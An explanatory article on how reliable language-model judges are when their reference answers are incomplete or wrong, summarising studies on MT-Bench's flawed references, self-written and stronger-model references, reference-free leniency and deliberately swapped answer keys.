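# How reliable language-model judges are when their reference material is incomplete or wrong

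## What a judge is given, and how that material can be flawed

A language-model judge is a large language model that reads another system's output, called the candidate answer, and returns a verdict or a score. Developers use judges because human graders are slow and expensive, and because older automatic methods, which look for an exact string or count overlapping words, mark down good answers that are worded unexpectedly. A judge can work from its instructions alone, but developers often also give it a reference, such as a model answer, a source document, an encyclopedia or an official register. References leave facts out and go out of date, and some contain mistakes. How these flaws affect the verdicts depends on what the reference was meant to do and whether the judge follows it.

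### A grading prompt

In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) print the prompt they used to grade the answers of 36 models on 15 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). In the prompt, the judge is an expert evaluator who must decide whether a response correctly answers a question. The response counts as correct only if its final answer means the same as the reference, and the judge must ignore any working before the final answer. The prompt then includes the instructions "Base your judgment solely on the information given. Do not rely on external knowledge." After these come marked-off slots for the question, the reference and the candidate answer, and finally a request for one of two fixed strings, one for true and one for false.

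A language model stores a large amount of information from its training, which researchers call parametric knowledge because it is held in the model's parameters rather than its input. A judge can therefore often answer a quiz question without an answer key. The instruction to ignore this external knowledge keeps a judge with a mistaken memory from overruling a correct reference. When the reference is wrong, though, the judge is barred from using the only knowledge that could have helped it catch the mistake.

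Current judges have little trouble comparing a short answer with a short reference. The tasks were multiple-choice questions, short extracts from a passage, and mathematics problems with a definite solution. Eleven people made 3,212 annotations on a sample of the answers, and their labels matched those of the judge, Nemotron-Super-v1.5, in 97.5% of cases. Of the 80 disagreements, a third concerned answers that a reader could fairly grade either way, and another 22% concerned long answers with several sub-answers. Most of the rest were plain misreadings, of which the humans made slightly more than the judge. The harder questions are what the reference contains and what a mismatch with it proves.

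### Four kinds of reference

Some references give the one right answer to a question. TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions, has a list of accepted short answers for each question, and these lists together form the benchmark's answer key. If a question's list is complete and correct, an answer that matches nothing on it is wrong.

Other references are each one of many acceptable outputs, such as a model translation or an official's reply to a letter. In *Beyond Case Law*, Chae, Yeom and colleagues (2026) collected 876 questions about fire-safety rules from South Korea's public petition portal, along with the National Fire Agency's replies. Each reply is authoritative, but the officer could have worded it differently or made it longer or shorter, so a candidate answer that differs from it may be just as good.

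A reference can also be a source that the output must agree with, such as the article behind a summary or the passages behind a search tool's answer. The judge's task is then to assess only that agreement, so it should accept a faithful summary of a mistaken article and count a true statement with no basis in the article as a fault.

Sources can be incomplete in ways that are hard to see. Under the fire rules, for example, a storey counts as "windowless" if its qualifying openings add up to no more than 1/30 of its floor area. The decree with this rule leaves the definition of floor area to another decree, under the Building Act, which measures to the centrelines of the walls. If a judge has only the first decree, nothing in its source supports the correct answer about centrelines. Chae and colleagues ran this kind of test on models that answer questions, not on judges. They wrote 3,395 multiple-choice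 questions that each required two linked provisions, withheld one provision, and included an option saying that the information was insufficient. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, chose that option in 72.1% of cases, and four models with downloadable weights did so in 43% to 54%. In the remaining cases, the models chose an answer that the text they were given could not establish. Judges are the same sort of model, so they may do the same even when they are told to use only the source or can return a verdict of "not enough information".

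Finally, a judge may check claims against a record of facts, such as a register, an encyclopedia or a collection of the laws in force. Nobody compiled the record for the particular question, so a missing entry could mean either that the thing does not exist or that nobody entered it. Records also go out of date. South Korea split its fire-safety code into two new codes in 2022, and Chae and colleagues report that commercial search engines often still rank pages with the old code highest because those pages have accumulated many clicks. A judge that relied on those results could approve an answer that the new codes had made obsolete.

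### Agreement with the reference is not truth

A judge that obeys the prompt described above measures agreement with the reference, but readers mostly take its score as a measure of correctness. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, estimated how much the two can differ. They used answers from EVOUNA, a public dataset in which five question-answering systems respond to quiz and search questions, and whose labels record agreement with lists of reference answers. Annotators looked up the facts for 400 of the answers without seeing those lists. The "incorrect" labels were much less reliable than the "correct" ones. By the weighted estimate, about 30% of the answers labelled "incorrect" were factually correct, while about 4% of those labelled "correct" were not.

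When references are incomplete, judges that rely on them can mark down correct answers. Feng and colleagues found 26 answers in their development data that the reference lists had ruled out but annotators judged correct. Judges with only the references gave these answers mean scores of 0.29 to 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1, while judges that also had facts retrieved for the question gave them 0.65 to 0.78. Across 624 development answers, a judge that gave correct-or-incorrect verdicts based on the references was too strict 66 times and too lenient 5 times. Most of the strict errors occurred where the references were incomplete.

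The researchers' remedy is a grader named FactForm, which accepts answers that match the reference and checks the rest against evidence from Wikipedia. It searches for that evidence using only the question, so the candidate answer cannot influence the search. On fresh answers, the average of its two error rates was 0.077, compared with 0.112 for the best ordinary judge. The gain came entirely from answers that the references had rejected. On answers that the references had accepted, the ordinary judge did better (0.192 against 0.244), so FactForm may not improve grading where an answer key is complete and up to date. When GPT-6.1 Terra replaced DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the judge, FactForm no longer had the lower error rate. The study is a preprint about short factual answers in English, and its annotators were friends and colleagues of the researchers.

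### Two flaws and two errors

A reference is incomplete if it omits a fact that the right verdict requires, and inaccurate if it contains a false statement. Either flaw can lead a judge to raise a false alarm (fault something correct) or miss an error (pass something faulty). Researchers use different names for these errors. Chae and colleagues call the rejection of a correct answer a "false negative" because acceptance is their positive result, but in a study where the judge looks for violations, the same kind of mistake is a "false positive".

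| Flaw in the reference | How it produces a false alarm | How it produces a missed error |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete: a needed fact is absent | A true statement finds no support in the reference, and the judge faults it | The reference lacks the newer fact that would expose an outdated statement, and the judge passes it |
| Inaccurate: a statement is false | The right answer contradicts the reference, and the judge rejects it | The candidate answer repeats the reference's mistake, and the judge approves it |

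Errors that a judge misses because the reference is wrong are probably the hardest to find afterwards. The candidate answer agrees with the reference, so it looks the same as a correct answer, and a reviewer who inspects only the mismatches will never see it.

For an inaccurate reference, the table also assumes that the judge follows it, meaning that its verdict agrees with the reference. Judges sometimes override the reference instead. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) reports that grading becomes much less reliable when a reference answer conflicts with the knowledge stored in a judge's parameters, because judges then tend to disregard the reference, and that common changes to the prompt do not fix this. Overriding is a fault if the purpose is to test agreement with the reference. If the purpose is to find out what is true, overriding helps when the judge's knowledge is right and does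 harm when the reference is right.

### How often judges err with official answers

Judges also make mistakes when nobody has tampered with the reference, and the fire-safety study gives an estimate of how often. GPT-4o both answered the petition questions and judged the answers. As the judge, it saw each question, the answer and the Fire Agency's official reply, and returned a 1 if the answer was "factually correct and sufficiently comprehensive relative to the gold answer", and a 0 otherwise. Two of the paper's authors then rated the answers with access to the official reply and the relevant legal texts. Their agreement with each other, corrected for chance, was high (a kappa of 0.88, where the maximum is 1). The table shows the share of all answers that received each combination of judge and human verdicts.

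| | Humans: correct | Humans: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | 61.2% | 0.9% |
| Judge rejects | 10.8% | 27.1% |

Humans found 72.0% of the answers correct. The judge accepted 61.2 of those 72.0 percentage points and rejected the other 10.8, a false-alarm rate of 15%. Humans found the remaining 28.0% incorrect. The judge accepted 0.9 of those 28.0 points, so it missed 3.2% of the faulty answers.

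Balanced accuracy is the mean of the share of faulty items that the judge flags and the share of correct items that it leaves alone, here (0.968 + 0.850) / 2, or about 0.91. Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that were right, is 88.3%. The two figures are close here, but they can differ. A judge that accepted every answer in the fire-safety set would have a plain accuracy of 72% and a balanced accuracy of 0.5, the same as guessing. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) gives a realistic example from work at Meta, with 1,000 items of which 8.3% were violations. One judge caught 76% of the violations and cleared 85% of the harmless items, while a second caught 57% and cleared 92%. The second judge has the higher plain accuracy (0.90 against 0.85) because harmless items are so common, but the first has the higher balanced accuracy (0.81 against 0.75) because it catches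 more violations.

The error rates also determine how far a judge distorts a system's score. If x is the true share of correct answers, the judge will report

reported share = (share of correct answers accepted) × x + (share of faulty answers accepted) × (1 − x).

With the fire-safety figures, this gives 0.85 × 0.72 + 0.032 × 0.28, or 62.1%, about ten points below the human figure. Collot and colleagues also derive that the judge shrinks the true difference between two systems, multiplying it by the gap between its two acceptance rates. Here that gap is about 0.82, so a real lead of ten points would show up as roughly eight. This holds only if the judge errs equally often on both systems, and a flawed reference can easily break that condition, for instance when one system tends to give details that the reference lacks. According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026),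 most evaluation pipelines either treat a judge's output as the truth or apply rough corrections, though one can build the error rates into the estimate.

The judge rejected many good answers, which Chae and colleagues attribute mainly to the terseness of the official replies. The judge treated each reply as the only right answer, rather than one of many acceptable ones, and tended to penalise answers that gave more detail. In one example, a petitioner asked whether the open-air parts of a vehicle ramp could do without fire detectors. The official reply named one exemption that might apply and advised asking the local fire station. GPT-4o listed eight exemptions from the technical standard, including the relevant one. The judge rejected this answer, although the humans accepted it. The rejection is somewhat understandable, since the list also covered places such as bathrooms and foundries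 and did not single out the exemption that fitted the ramp.

The 3.2% figure has weaker support, because it comes from a very small group of answers and the paper's own example from that group is questionable. In that example, the official reply told a military unit to ask the Ministry of National Defense about a date, but GPT-4o's answer pointed to the fire authorities. The commentary beside the example defends GPT-4o's advice as correct, which contradicts the human label. A few such labels could change the rate considerably. GPT-4o was also judging its own answers, which may have made it more lenient than a different judge would have been.

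Still, other measurements show a similar tilt toward rejecting correct answers. In the study by Feng and colleagues, which used another language, another subject and a much newer model, the binary judge given only the references rejected about 20% of factually correct answers and accepted about 3% of wrong ones. *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) had earlier tested thirteen judges on 400 TriviaQA questions, chosen because human graders almost never disagree about them. The judges closest to the human verdicts rejected more correct answers than they accepted wrong ones, and even their scores differed from the human scores by up to five points. Several judges sometimes failed an answer that repeated a reference answer word for word. Incomplete answers had the opposite effect, and GPT-4 Turbo caught only about a third of them. These models are now old, and current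 judges probably no longer fail answers that match a reference exactly.

If a judge rejects 20% of correct answers with a damaged reference but already rejected 15% with the sound one, the damage accounts for only 5 percentage points. To isolate the effect, researchers have to give the same judge the same answers with both versions of the reference, then compare each of its two error rates separately. Even that comparison can understate the problem, because a reference treated as sound, like the Fire Agency's brief replies, may already be incomplete. The false alarms it causes are then counted as part of the judge's normal performance.

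## MT-Bench and reference answers written by a model

Developers often have a language model write the references instead of paying experts. One example is MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations published in 2023 for comparing chatbots. Its usual judge was GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model. The judge had no reference for open-ended requests, such as one for a travel blog post about Hawaii. The mathematics and reasoning questions mostly have one right answer, so for these the judge also saw a reference answer written by GPT-4.

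Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, reviewed the 40 reference answers in those two categories and found that 15 (37.5%) were wrong or inconsistent. They call an answer inconsistent if its final result is right but the reasoning behind it is invalid. The first version of the paper, from March 2025, gives the percentage as 35%, which the April 2026 revision corrects.

One of the wrong references answers a question about the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3). When one corner is at the origin, the area is ½|x₁y₂ − x₂y₁|, where (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂) are the other two corners. Here that is ½|(−1)(3) − (3)(1)| = ½|−3 − 3| = 3. The reference gives 0, which would be correct only if all three points were on one line, and (−1, 1) is not on the line through the other two. A single sign error would produce this answer, since −3 + 3 = 0.

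A judge that follows this reference rejects every model that answers 3 and approves any model that makes the same mistake as the reference. The inconsistent references do less harm if the judge checks only final answers, but they can mislead a judge that compares the working line by line. Forty questions are a small sample, and GPT-4 was much weaker at mathematics than current models, so the 37.5% is not a reliable estimate of how often a 2026 model would write a wrong reference.

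### Judges with and without a correct reference

Krumdick and colleagues then measured how much the reference matters. They wrote correct versions of the 40 MT-Bench references and added 160 business and finance questions that financial professionals had written and answered. One question is how a company should record a two-year telephone lease with payments of $3,000, $9,000 and $9,000, when nine months of the lease fall in the current year. The expense for the year is $21,000 / 2 × 9/12 = $7,875, and since the company has paid only $3,000, it must accrue another $4,875. A model can answer such a question fluently and still make a mistake at any of several steps.

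Six models answered all 200 questions, and three people labelled each of the 1,200 responses. The labellers had the human-written reference and could look things up, though not with a chatbot. They marked a response incorrect if any part of it was wrong. The researchers dropped the responses that had no majority label or a majority of "not sure", about 14% of the total, leaving 1,036.

Five of the six models also served as judges. In single grading, a judge read one response and marked it correct or incorrect. In pairwise grading, it read one correct and one incorrect response to the same question and picked the better one. Each judge graded with no reference, with its own answer as the reference, or with the human-written answer. The prompt had the same wording for both kinds of reference and included the sentence "The reference answer is always correct," so a judge whose own answer was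 wrong was still instructed to treat it as correct.

The measure of success was Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose the humans and the judge each call 60% of the responses correct. If they assigned these labels at random, they would still agree on 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52%, of the responses. If they actually agree on 75%, kappa is (0.75 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or about 0.48. GPT-4o also had a kappa of 0.48 when it judged without a reference in the first version of the study. The 2026 revision changes several numbers, so the table gives both versions.

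| GPT-4o in single grading (kappa) | No reference | Its own answer | Human-written answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions, 2025 version | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Questions GPT-4o got wrong, 2025 version | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Questions GPT-4o got wrong, 2026 revision | 0.16 ± 0.14 | 0.13 ± 0.14 | 0.81 ± 0.13 |
| Questions GPT-4o got right, 2026 revision | 0.46 ± 0.07 | 0.52 ± 0.06 | 0.59 ± 0.06 |

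On the questions that GPT-4o had got wrong, its verdicts without a correct reference were slightly better than chance. Using its own answer as the reference seemed to help a little in the first version and hurt a little in the revision, but both differences are far smaller than the margins of error. The human-written answer made a large difference in both versions. In the last column, GPT-4o surprisingly agreed with humans more on the questions it had failed (0.81) than on those it had answered correctly (0.59). The two groups contain different questions, with different shares of correct responses, and kappa is sensitive to that share, so it is safer to compare figures within a row than between rows.

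Pairwise grading showed the same pattern more strongly. On the questions GPT-4o had failed, its kappa was 0.30 without a reference, 0.16 with its own answer as the reference and 0.83 with the human reference. Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, did no better than guessing on the questions it had failed; its kappa was −0.08 with or without its own answer.

A weak judge with a good reference can outperform a strong judge without one. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, answered 46% of the finance questions correctly, compared with 68% for GPT-4o. With human-written references, Qwen's kappa in single grading was 0.54 on the questions it had answered correctly and 0.56 on those it had failed. Without references, GPT-4o's was 0.46 and 0.16. The two judges failed different questions, so these figures are not strictly comparable, but Krumdick and colleagues report that the small model can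 also do better on the same set of responses.

The comparison favours the human-written references to some degree, because the labellers used them too. If one of those references was incomplete, the labellers and the judge could both have rejected the same good response, and this would have counted as agreement. Expert-written answer keys also contain errors.

### Correct, irrelevant and wrong references

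A human-written reference might help because it is correct, or because people write better explanations than models do. To separate the two, Krumdick and colleagues used GPT-4o's answers as references for the questions that labellers judged it had answered correctly. For bad references, they used either an answer to an unrelated question or the human-written answer after a person had edited it to reach a false conclusion in the same style. The table gives the kappa for five judges together, first on all these questions and then split by whether the judge could answer them.

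| Reference | All questions | Judge could answer | Judge could not answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o's, verified by people | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| None | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.22 |
| Answer to another question | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.09 |
| Human-written, edited to be wrong | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.24 |

The margins of error are between 0.06 and 0.10, so the verified GPT-4o answers did nearly as well as the human ones. Krumdick and colleagues conclude that the correctness of the reference matters most, and that a developer can let a model write the references as long as people check them, which would have been necessary for MT-Bench's references.

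An edited reference was worse than none. With it, the judges rejected many correct responses and passed few faulty ones, as one would expect if they followed the wrong reference. Irrelevant references did not have this effect, probably because a judge can recognize that they don't address the question. The effect of a wrong reference depended on whether the judge could answer the question itself. On questions it could not answer, the wrong reference made little difference (kappa was 0.24, against 0.22 with no reference). On questions it could answer, kappa fell from 0.56 to 0.22, which removed most of the benefit of being able to answer.

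The judges did not always follow the edited references. Almost any correct response contradicts an edited reference, so a judge that always followed the reference would have rejected nearly all correct responses, but the judges accepted some. In most of these cases, they misread the texts and claimed that the reference and the response agreed. GPT-4o sometimes identified the mistake and overrode the reference. One question was how annuities differ from individual retirement accounts, the tax-advantaged savings accounts common in the United States, and the edited reference swapped the two definitions. GPT-4o wrote that the reference was inaccurate and marked the response correct, despite the instruction that the reference is always correct. Krumdick and colleagues saw this several times in the first version of the study, but only with GPT-4o.

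### When the judge writes its own reference

MT-Bench used self-written references, with GPT-4 judging answers against its own solutions. Developers like the method because it costs little and needs no expert. A judge's own answer adds no new information, but it can give the judge a definite answer to compare against before it reads a persuasive response. On questions that Phi-4 had answered correctly, Phi-4's pairwise kappa rose from 0.67 without a reference to 0.88 with its own answer, almost as high as with a human-written reference (0.91).

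If the judge's own answer is wrong, the same procedure grades responses against a wrong answer. A judge that calculates an area of 0 for the triangle will reject a response that says 3. It will also approve a response with the same sign error, and the agreement between the two calculations will make the wrong answer seem better supported. Responses written by the judge itself are the most likely to repeat its mistakes. Krumdick and colleagues found that judges passed faulty responses more often when they had written the responses themselves, and the gap was especially large when they had no reference or only one they had written.

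Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do Before You Judge*, studied this more systematically. They took 100 questions from each of 21 tasks, had three weaker models answer them, and asked 11 stronger models to judge the answers. They first checked whether judges grade answers better when they can answer the question themselves. The effect looked very large at first. On MMLU Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects, the judges' F1 scores were between 86% and 91% on questions they could answer and between 33% and 55% on the rest. F1 combines the share of accepted answers that are correct with the share of correct answers that the judge accepts.

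Much of that gap is an artefact. Questions that are easy for the judge are usually easy for the weaker models too, so most of the answers to them are correct. Judges also tend to be lenient. On MMLU Pro, the share of answers they marked correct was 11 to 22 percentage points higher than the share that were correct. A lenient judge gets a high F1 wherever most answers are correct, whether or not it can answer the question itself.

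Lin and colleagues therefore computed a partial correlation, which holds the correctness of the candidate answer fixed. Let G be 1 if the judge answers the question correctly, J be 1 if it grades the candidate answer correctly, and A be 1 if the candidate answer is correct, with each being 0 otherwise. If r stands for the ordinary correlation between two of these, the partial correlation between G and J is

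(r(G,J) − r(G,A) × r(J,A)) / √((1 − r(G,A)²)(1 − r(J,A)²)).

A value of 0 means that knowing the answer has no linear relationship with grading well, after controlling for whether the candidate was right. On MMLU Pro the values were between 0.13 and 0.29, which is a weak relationship. When the judges used their own answers as references, the values rose to between 0.41 and 0.59. The average increase across three representative datasets was about 0.35.

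The researchers present this as an advantage because it lets a developer choose a judge by how well it answers questions. It also makes the judge's verdicts depend more on its own answer, including when that answer is wrong. The method beat ordinary judging on MMLU Pro only for judges that could answer more than half of the questions themselves, and Lin and colleagues expect the threshold to differ between datasets. They warn that a judge may penalise a correct response for failing to match its own erroneous reference. Their evidence for this is indirect, a link between a judge's accuracy and the method's success, but it fits the kappas in *No Free Labels*.

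A developer cannot limit self-written references to the questions the judge answers correctly, because identifying those questions requires correct answers. A developer who had correct answers could give them to the judge as references instead.

### References from a stronger model

A model that knows more than the judge can add something. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, tested this on open-ended requests, where no program can check the answer. Eleven judges read two responses to a request and chose the better one, and their accuracy was how often they chose the response that humans had preferred. The judges were openly available models of various sizes, such as Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, all weaker than GPT-4o, which wrote the references. (A reference can also come from elsewhere, for instance from the history of an agent's earlier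 steps, as in *Judges Follow the Reference* (2026).)

The researchers' method, RefEval, is a prompt with detailed instructions for using the reference. It describes the reference as effective and factually correct, and instructs the judge to check facts against it, consider how the reference satisfies the request, and discourage material that goes beyond it. Across five datasets, RefEval reached 79.1%, against 72.3% for a plain prompt with no reference. The other conditions help explain this 6.8-point difference.

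| Prompt | Reference | Mean accuracy of 11 judges |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | None | 72.3% |
| Plain | The judge's own | 73.3% |
| Plain | GPT-4o's | 74.0% |
| Detailed | None | 73.7% |
| Detailed (RefEval) | GPT-4o's | 79.1% |

Under the plain prompt, the judges scored only 0.7 points higher with GPT-4o's references than with their own, a difference within the margin of error of about 1.5 points. With the detailed instructions, adding GPT-4o's reference raised scores by 5.4 points. So a better reference did little for these judges until the prompt explained how to use it. The gains were largest on a set of deliberately deceptive examples (from 61.7% to 74.9%) and small on MT-Bench (from 74.6% to 76.7%).

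These results are compatible with the failures in MT-Bench. Shi and colleagues treat GPT-4o as an oracle, but the 79.1% already reflects any mistakes in its references, because the final comparison is with human preferences. For judges this much weaker than GPT-4o, the references evidently helped more than they hurt. The result doesn't show how a wrong reference affected the verdicts on its own question. According to the paper, GPT-4o itself also judged better when it had high-quality human-written references.

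RefEval's instruction to discourage anything beyond the reference could cause problems in other settings, because a judge following it will probably penalise a good answer when the reference is terse. GPT-4o did this with the fire-safety replies even without such an instruction.

The choice of reference matters more when the judge's verdicts are used for training. Shi and colleagues had two small models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B, compare their own outputs using references from DeepSeek-V3, then trained the models to prefer the outputs they had chosen. On average, the models scored 5.3 points higher on AlpacaEval and 3.6 points higher on Arena-Hard than with the same training without references. Both benchmarks rely on language-model judges, so some of the gain may reflect such judges' preferences.

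### How much depends on old models

Almost all of these figures come from models that developers have since replaced. GPT-4 wrote the MT-Bench references, and the judges in *No Free Labels* were GPT-4o and open models of the same period, such as Llama 3.3 70B. Lin and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 and 2.0 and other models of that period, and RefEval's judges were older still. A current model would answer many of the same questions correctly, so it would lose less by working without a reference. The exact kappas are therefore out of date, but a judge's reliability probably still depends on whether it can answer the question, since developers keep writing benchmarks that the newest models fail.

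There is some evidence from newer models that a good reference can still make up for a weaker judge, at least on questions with one right answer. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested 14 fast "decision models", which are meant to replace slower judges, on JudgeBench, a collection of response pairs in which one is correct. With a reference answer, 11 of the 14 reached 90% to 93% accuracy, not significantly different from Anthropic's Opus or from GPT-5.6 when it reasoned before judging. Six were significantly more accurate than GPT-5.6 without reasoning.

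The same paper also found that judges sometimes do worse with references than with checklists of requirements. One model, Kev-4B, reached 88% on JudgeBench with a reference, but on a test of precise instruction-following it reached only 28% with a reference, against 50% with a checklist. This makes sense for a request such as a poem of exactly six lines, because a seven-line poem can closely resemble the reference, while a checklist would include the line count. On the larger benchmark that contains this test, 11 of the 14 models did worse with references than with checklists. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) likewise finds references useful when only one answer will do, and harmful when the reference is just one of several good outputs. RefEval is an exception because it improved verdicts on open-ended requests, but its prompt still told the judges to follow the original instruction.

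### Judging with no reference

A developer may prefer to use no references if wrong ones do harm and correct ones are expensive. The main risk then is that judges will be too lenient. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) had 12 judges rate responses to 5,000 prompts one at a time. The scores bunched near the top of the scale because most responses look good in isolation. The scores also changed from one run to the next. The judges in *Do Before You Judge* were lenient too, and called too many answers correct.

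Chalamalasetti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, tested the effect of adding a reference answer in three languages. They first checked what each judge knew about the task, then varied whether the prompt contained a reference answer and where it appeared. Without one, the judges gave too much credit to incorrect answers. Adding one reversed up to 85% of the correct-or-incorrect verdicts, though this was the most extreme result and not typical. A comparison with human labels on part of the data showed that the changes generally improved the verdicts.

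Leniency is the opposite of the strictness that Feng and colleagues found in a judge given lists of accepted answers. Giving a lenient judge an incomplete reference may therefore reduce missed errors but increase false alarms.

A judge can still be too lenient when its reference is correct. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) tested two open judges, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, on questions about perovskite solar cells whose correct answers were calculated. Neither judge could reliably tell correct answers from incorrect ones without the answer key. With the key, the smaller judge, Qwen3-8B, reached a kappa of 0.62 on 4,530 answers, but it still accepted 17.0% of the wrong answers and rejected 7.3% of the correct ones. It marked 32.5% of the answers correct, while its error rates imply that the true share was about 20.5%, since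 0.927 × 0.205 + 0.170 × 0.795 = 0.325. Because most of the answers were wrong, even a moderate rate of missed errors inflated the share marked correct by 12 points.

Chalamalasetti and Vajjala recommend testing a judge on a sample with reference answers before using it without them. The developer has the judge grade the sample with and without the references, then counts the verdicts that change. This requires far fewer references than grading everything against one, so people can check them all. MT-Bench's original reference answers would not have been reliable enough for this test, because some of the changed verdicts would have been correct before the judge saw the references.

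## Factual questions with deliberately swapped reference answers

In the experiments by Krumdick and colleagues, judges mostly followed references that a person had edited to be wrong, although GPT-4o overrode a few of them. *Judging Against the Reference*, which Lee, Hwang and colleagues released in January 2026, tests for such overrides on a larger scale. The researchers replaced the correct reference answers to about 3,450 factual questions with wrong ones and checked whether thirteen judges still graded by the reference. They count every override as a failure because they hold that a judge with a reference should measure only agreement with it.

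### Two references and two candidate answers

One question asks who won the award for best goalkeeper at the 2006 football World Cup. The original reference answer is Gianluigi Buffon. A "plausible swap" replaces it with a mistake that a person might make. GPT-5 supplied these mistakes, and for this question it gave Jens Lehmann, another goalkeeper. A "random swap" replaces the original with an answer of the same broad type, such as a person or a number, from another question in the dataset. Here it was Joyce John II, who isn't a footballer.

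GPT-4o then wrote two candidate answers for each swap, one giving the original answer and the other the swapped answer. Pairing each candidate with each of the two references gives four combinations.

| Reference | Candidate answer | Verdict that counts as right | Is the candidate true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffon | Buffon won | Correct | Yes |
| Buffon | Lehmann won | Incorrect | No |
| Lehmann | Lehmann won | Correct | No |
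| Lehmann | Buffon won | Incorrect | Yes |

Each judge gets an accuracy for each reference:

accuracy with the original reference = ½ × (share of original answers accepted + share of swapped answers rejected)

accuracy with the swapped reference = ½ × (share of swapped answers accepted + share of original answers rejected)

The reference-polarity accuracy gap, or RPAG, is the first figure minus the second. A judge that always follows the reference scores 100% both times, so its gap is 0. A judge that ignores the reference and grades by the truth scores 100% and then 0%, a gap of 100 points. A judge that rejects everything once the reference is wrong scores 50% the second time.

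The questions came from four public datasets. NQ-Open has questions people typed into Google, SciQ has science exam questions, PopQA has questions about people and things of varying fame, and FreshQA includes questions whose answers change over time. The researchers used 1,000 questions from each of the first three and 452 from FreshQA. They kept a swapped answer only if none of the thirteen judges took it to be correct, so every wrong reference conflicted with the judges' stored knowledge.

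For the main runs, Lee and colleagues used a popular grading prompt that OpenAI had published with its SimpleQA benchmark. The prompt labels the reference the "gold target" and allows three grades: correct, incorrect or not attempted. It doesn't forbid outside knowledge. Under its rules, a guess counts as correct only if the response contains "no incorrect information or contradictions", which a judge could read as an invitation to check the facts. The ambiguous wording may therefore explain some of the cases in which judges overrode the reference.

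### How far accuracy fell

All the judges graded well with the original references. With random swaps on SciQ, eleven of the thirteen scored below 60%, where chance is about 50%.

| Judge (SciQ) | Original reference | Random swap | Gap, random swap | Gap, plausible swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 48.7 | 22.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 97.8% | 56.7% | 41.1 | 16.4 |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 2.3 | 1.3 |
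| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0% | 36.2% | 59.8 | 13.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 92.7% | 35.1% | 57.6 | 15.7 |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% | 49.3 | 19.1 |
| Qwen-3-30B, thinking version | 99.0% | 85.2% | 13.8 | 3.5 |
| Qwen-3-4B, thinking version | 98.3% | 58.3% | 40.0 | 10.4 |

The thinking versions are models whose developers trained them to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering.

The gaps were smaller on the other datasets. With random swaps, GPT-4o's gap was 37.3 points on NQ-Open, 32.8 on FreshQA and 27.1 on PopQA. Lee and colleagues suggest that PopQA was easier because it consists mostly of "who" questions, which still make sense with a different name as the answer, while SciQ covers stable scientific facts that models know well.

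The way the researchers made the random swaps may also have contributed. They matched answers by named-entity type (person, place, date and so on), but many science answers are common nouns, such as "volcanoes", that fit none of these types. Only four of the SciQ questions had a person as the answer. If the researchers put the leftover nouns into one group, many of the random references on SciQ would have been nonsense, and a judge might reasonably have treated them as data errors.

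Plausible swaps are more like the mistakes in real answer keys, and judges followed them much more often. On NQ-Open, eleven of the thirteen judges had a gap below 6 points, and the largest gap was GPT-4o's, at 13.0. These results are closer to Krumdick and colleagues' findings with carefully edited references than the headline figures are.

### Rejecting both answers

Lee and colleagues report that judges fail most often when both the reference and the candidate answer are swapped, as when a judge sees the Lehmann reference and still rejects the Lehmann answer. Their breakdown by pairing shows this for some judges but not others. The next table gives their figures for random swaps on SciQ, as the share of answers each judge accepted when the reference was wrong.

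| Judge | False answers that match the reference | True answers that contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| Always follows the reference | 100% | 0% |
| Always grades by the truth | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 14.0% | 14.5% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 14.7% | 16.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 32.1% | 18.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 47.1% | 76.9% |
| Qwen-3-4B, thinking version | 92.7% | 76.0% |
| Qwen-3-30B, thinking version | 94.4% | 25.4% |
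| GPT-5 | 98.8% | 8.2% |

GPT-4o rejected about 86% of the answers, whether they were true or false. If it had ignored the reference and graded from memory, it would have accepted the true ones. It graded as though an answer had to agree with both the reference and its stored knowledge, which is impossible when the two conflict. Qwen-3-30B did the same.

The small thinking model did nearly the opposite. It accepted most of the false answers because they matched the reference, and most of the true answers as well, as though matching either the reference or the truth was enough. Its accuracy (58.3%) is not far from GPT-4o's (49.8%), but a developer using GPT-4o as the judge would see nearly every system fail these questions, while one using the small model would see nearly every system pass. GPT-5, both thinking models and Qwen-2.5-72B were wrong most often when judging a true answer against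 a wrong reference.

Plausible swaps changed the pattern for several open models. Qwen-3-30B now accepted 81.8% of the false answers that matched the reference. Its more common error was accepting true answers that contradicted the reference, which it did 36.6% of the time. Some of this is ordinary leniency, since the same judge accepted 16.5% of the plausible false answers when the reference was right. Perhaps 20 of the 36.6 percentage points therefore came from its knowledge of the true answer.

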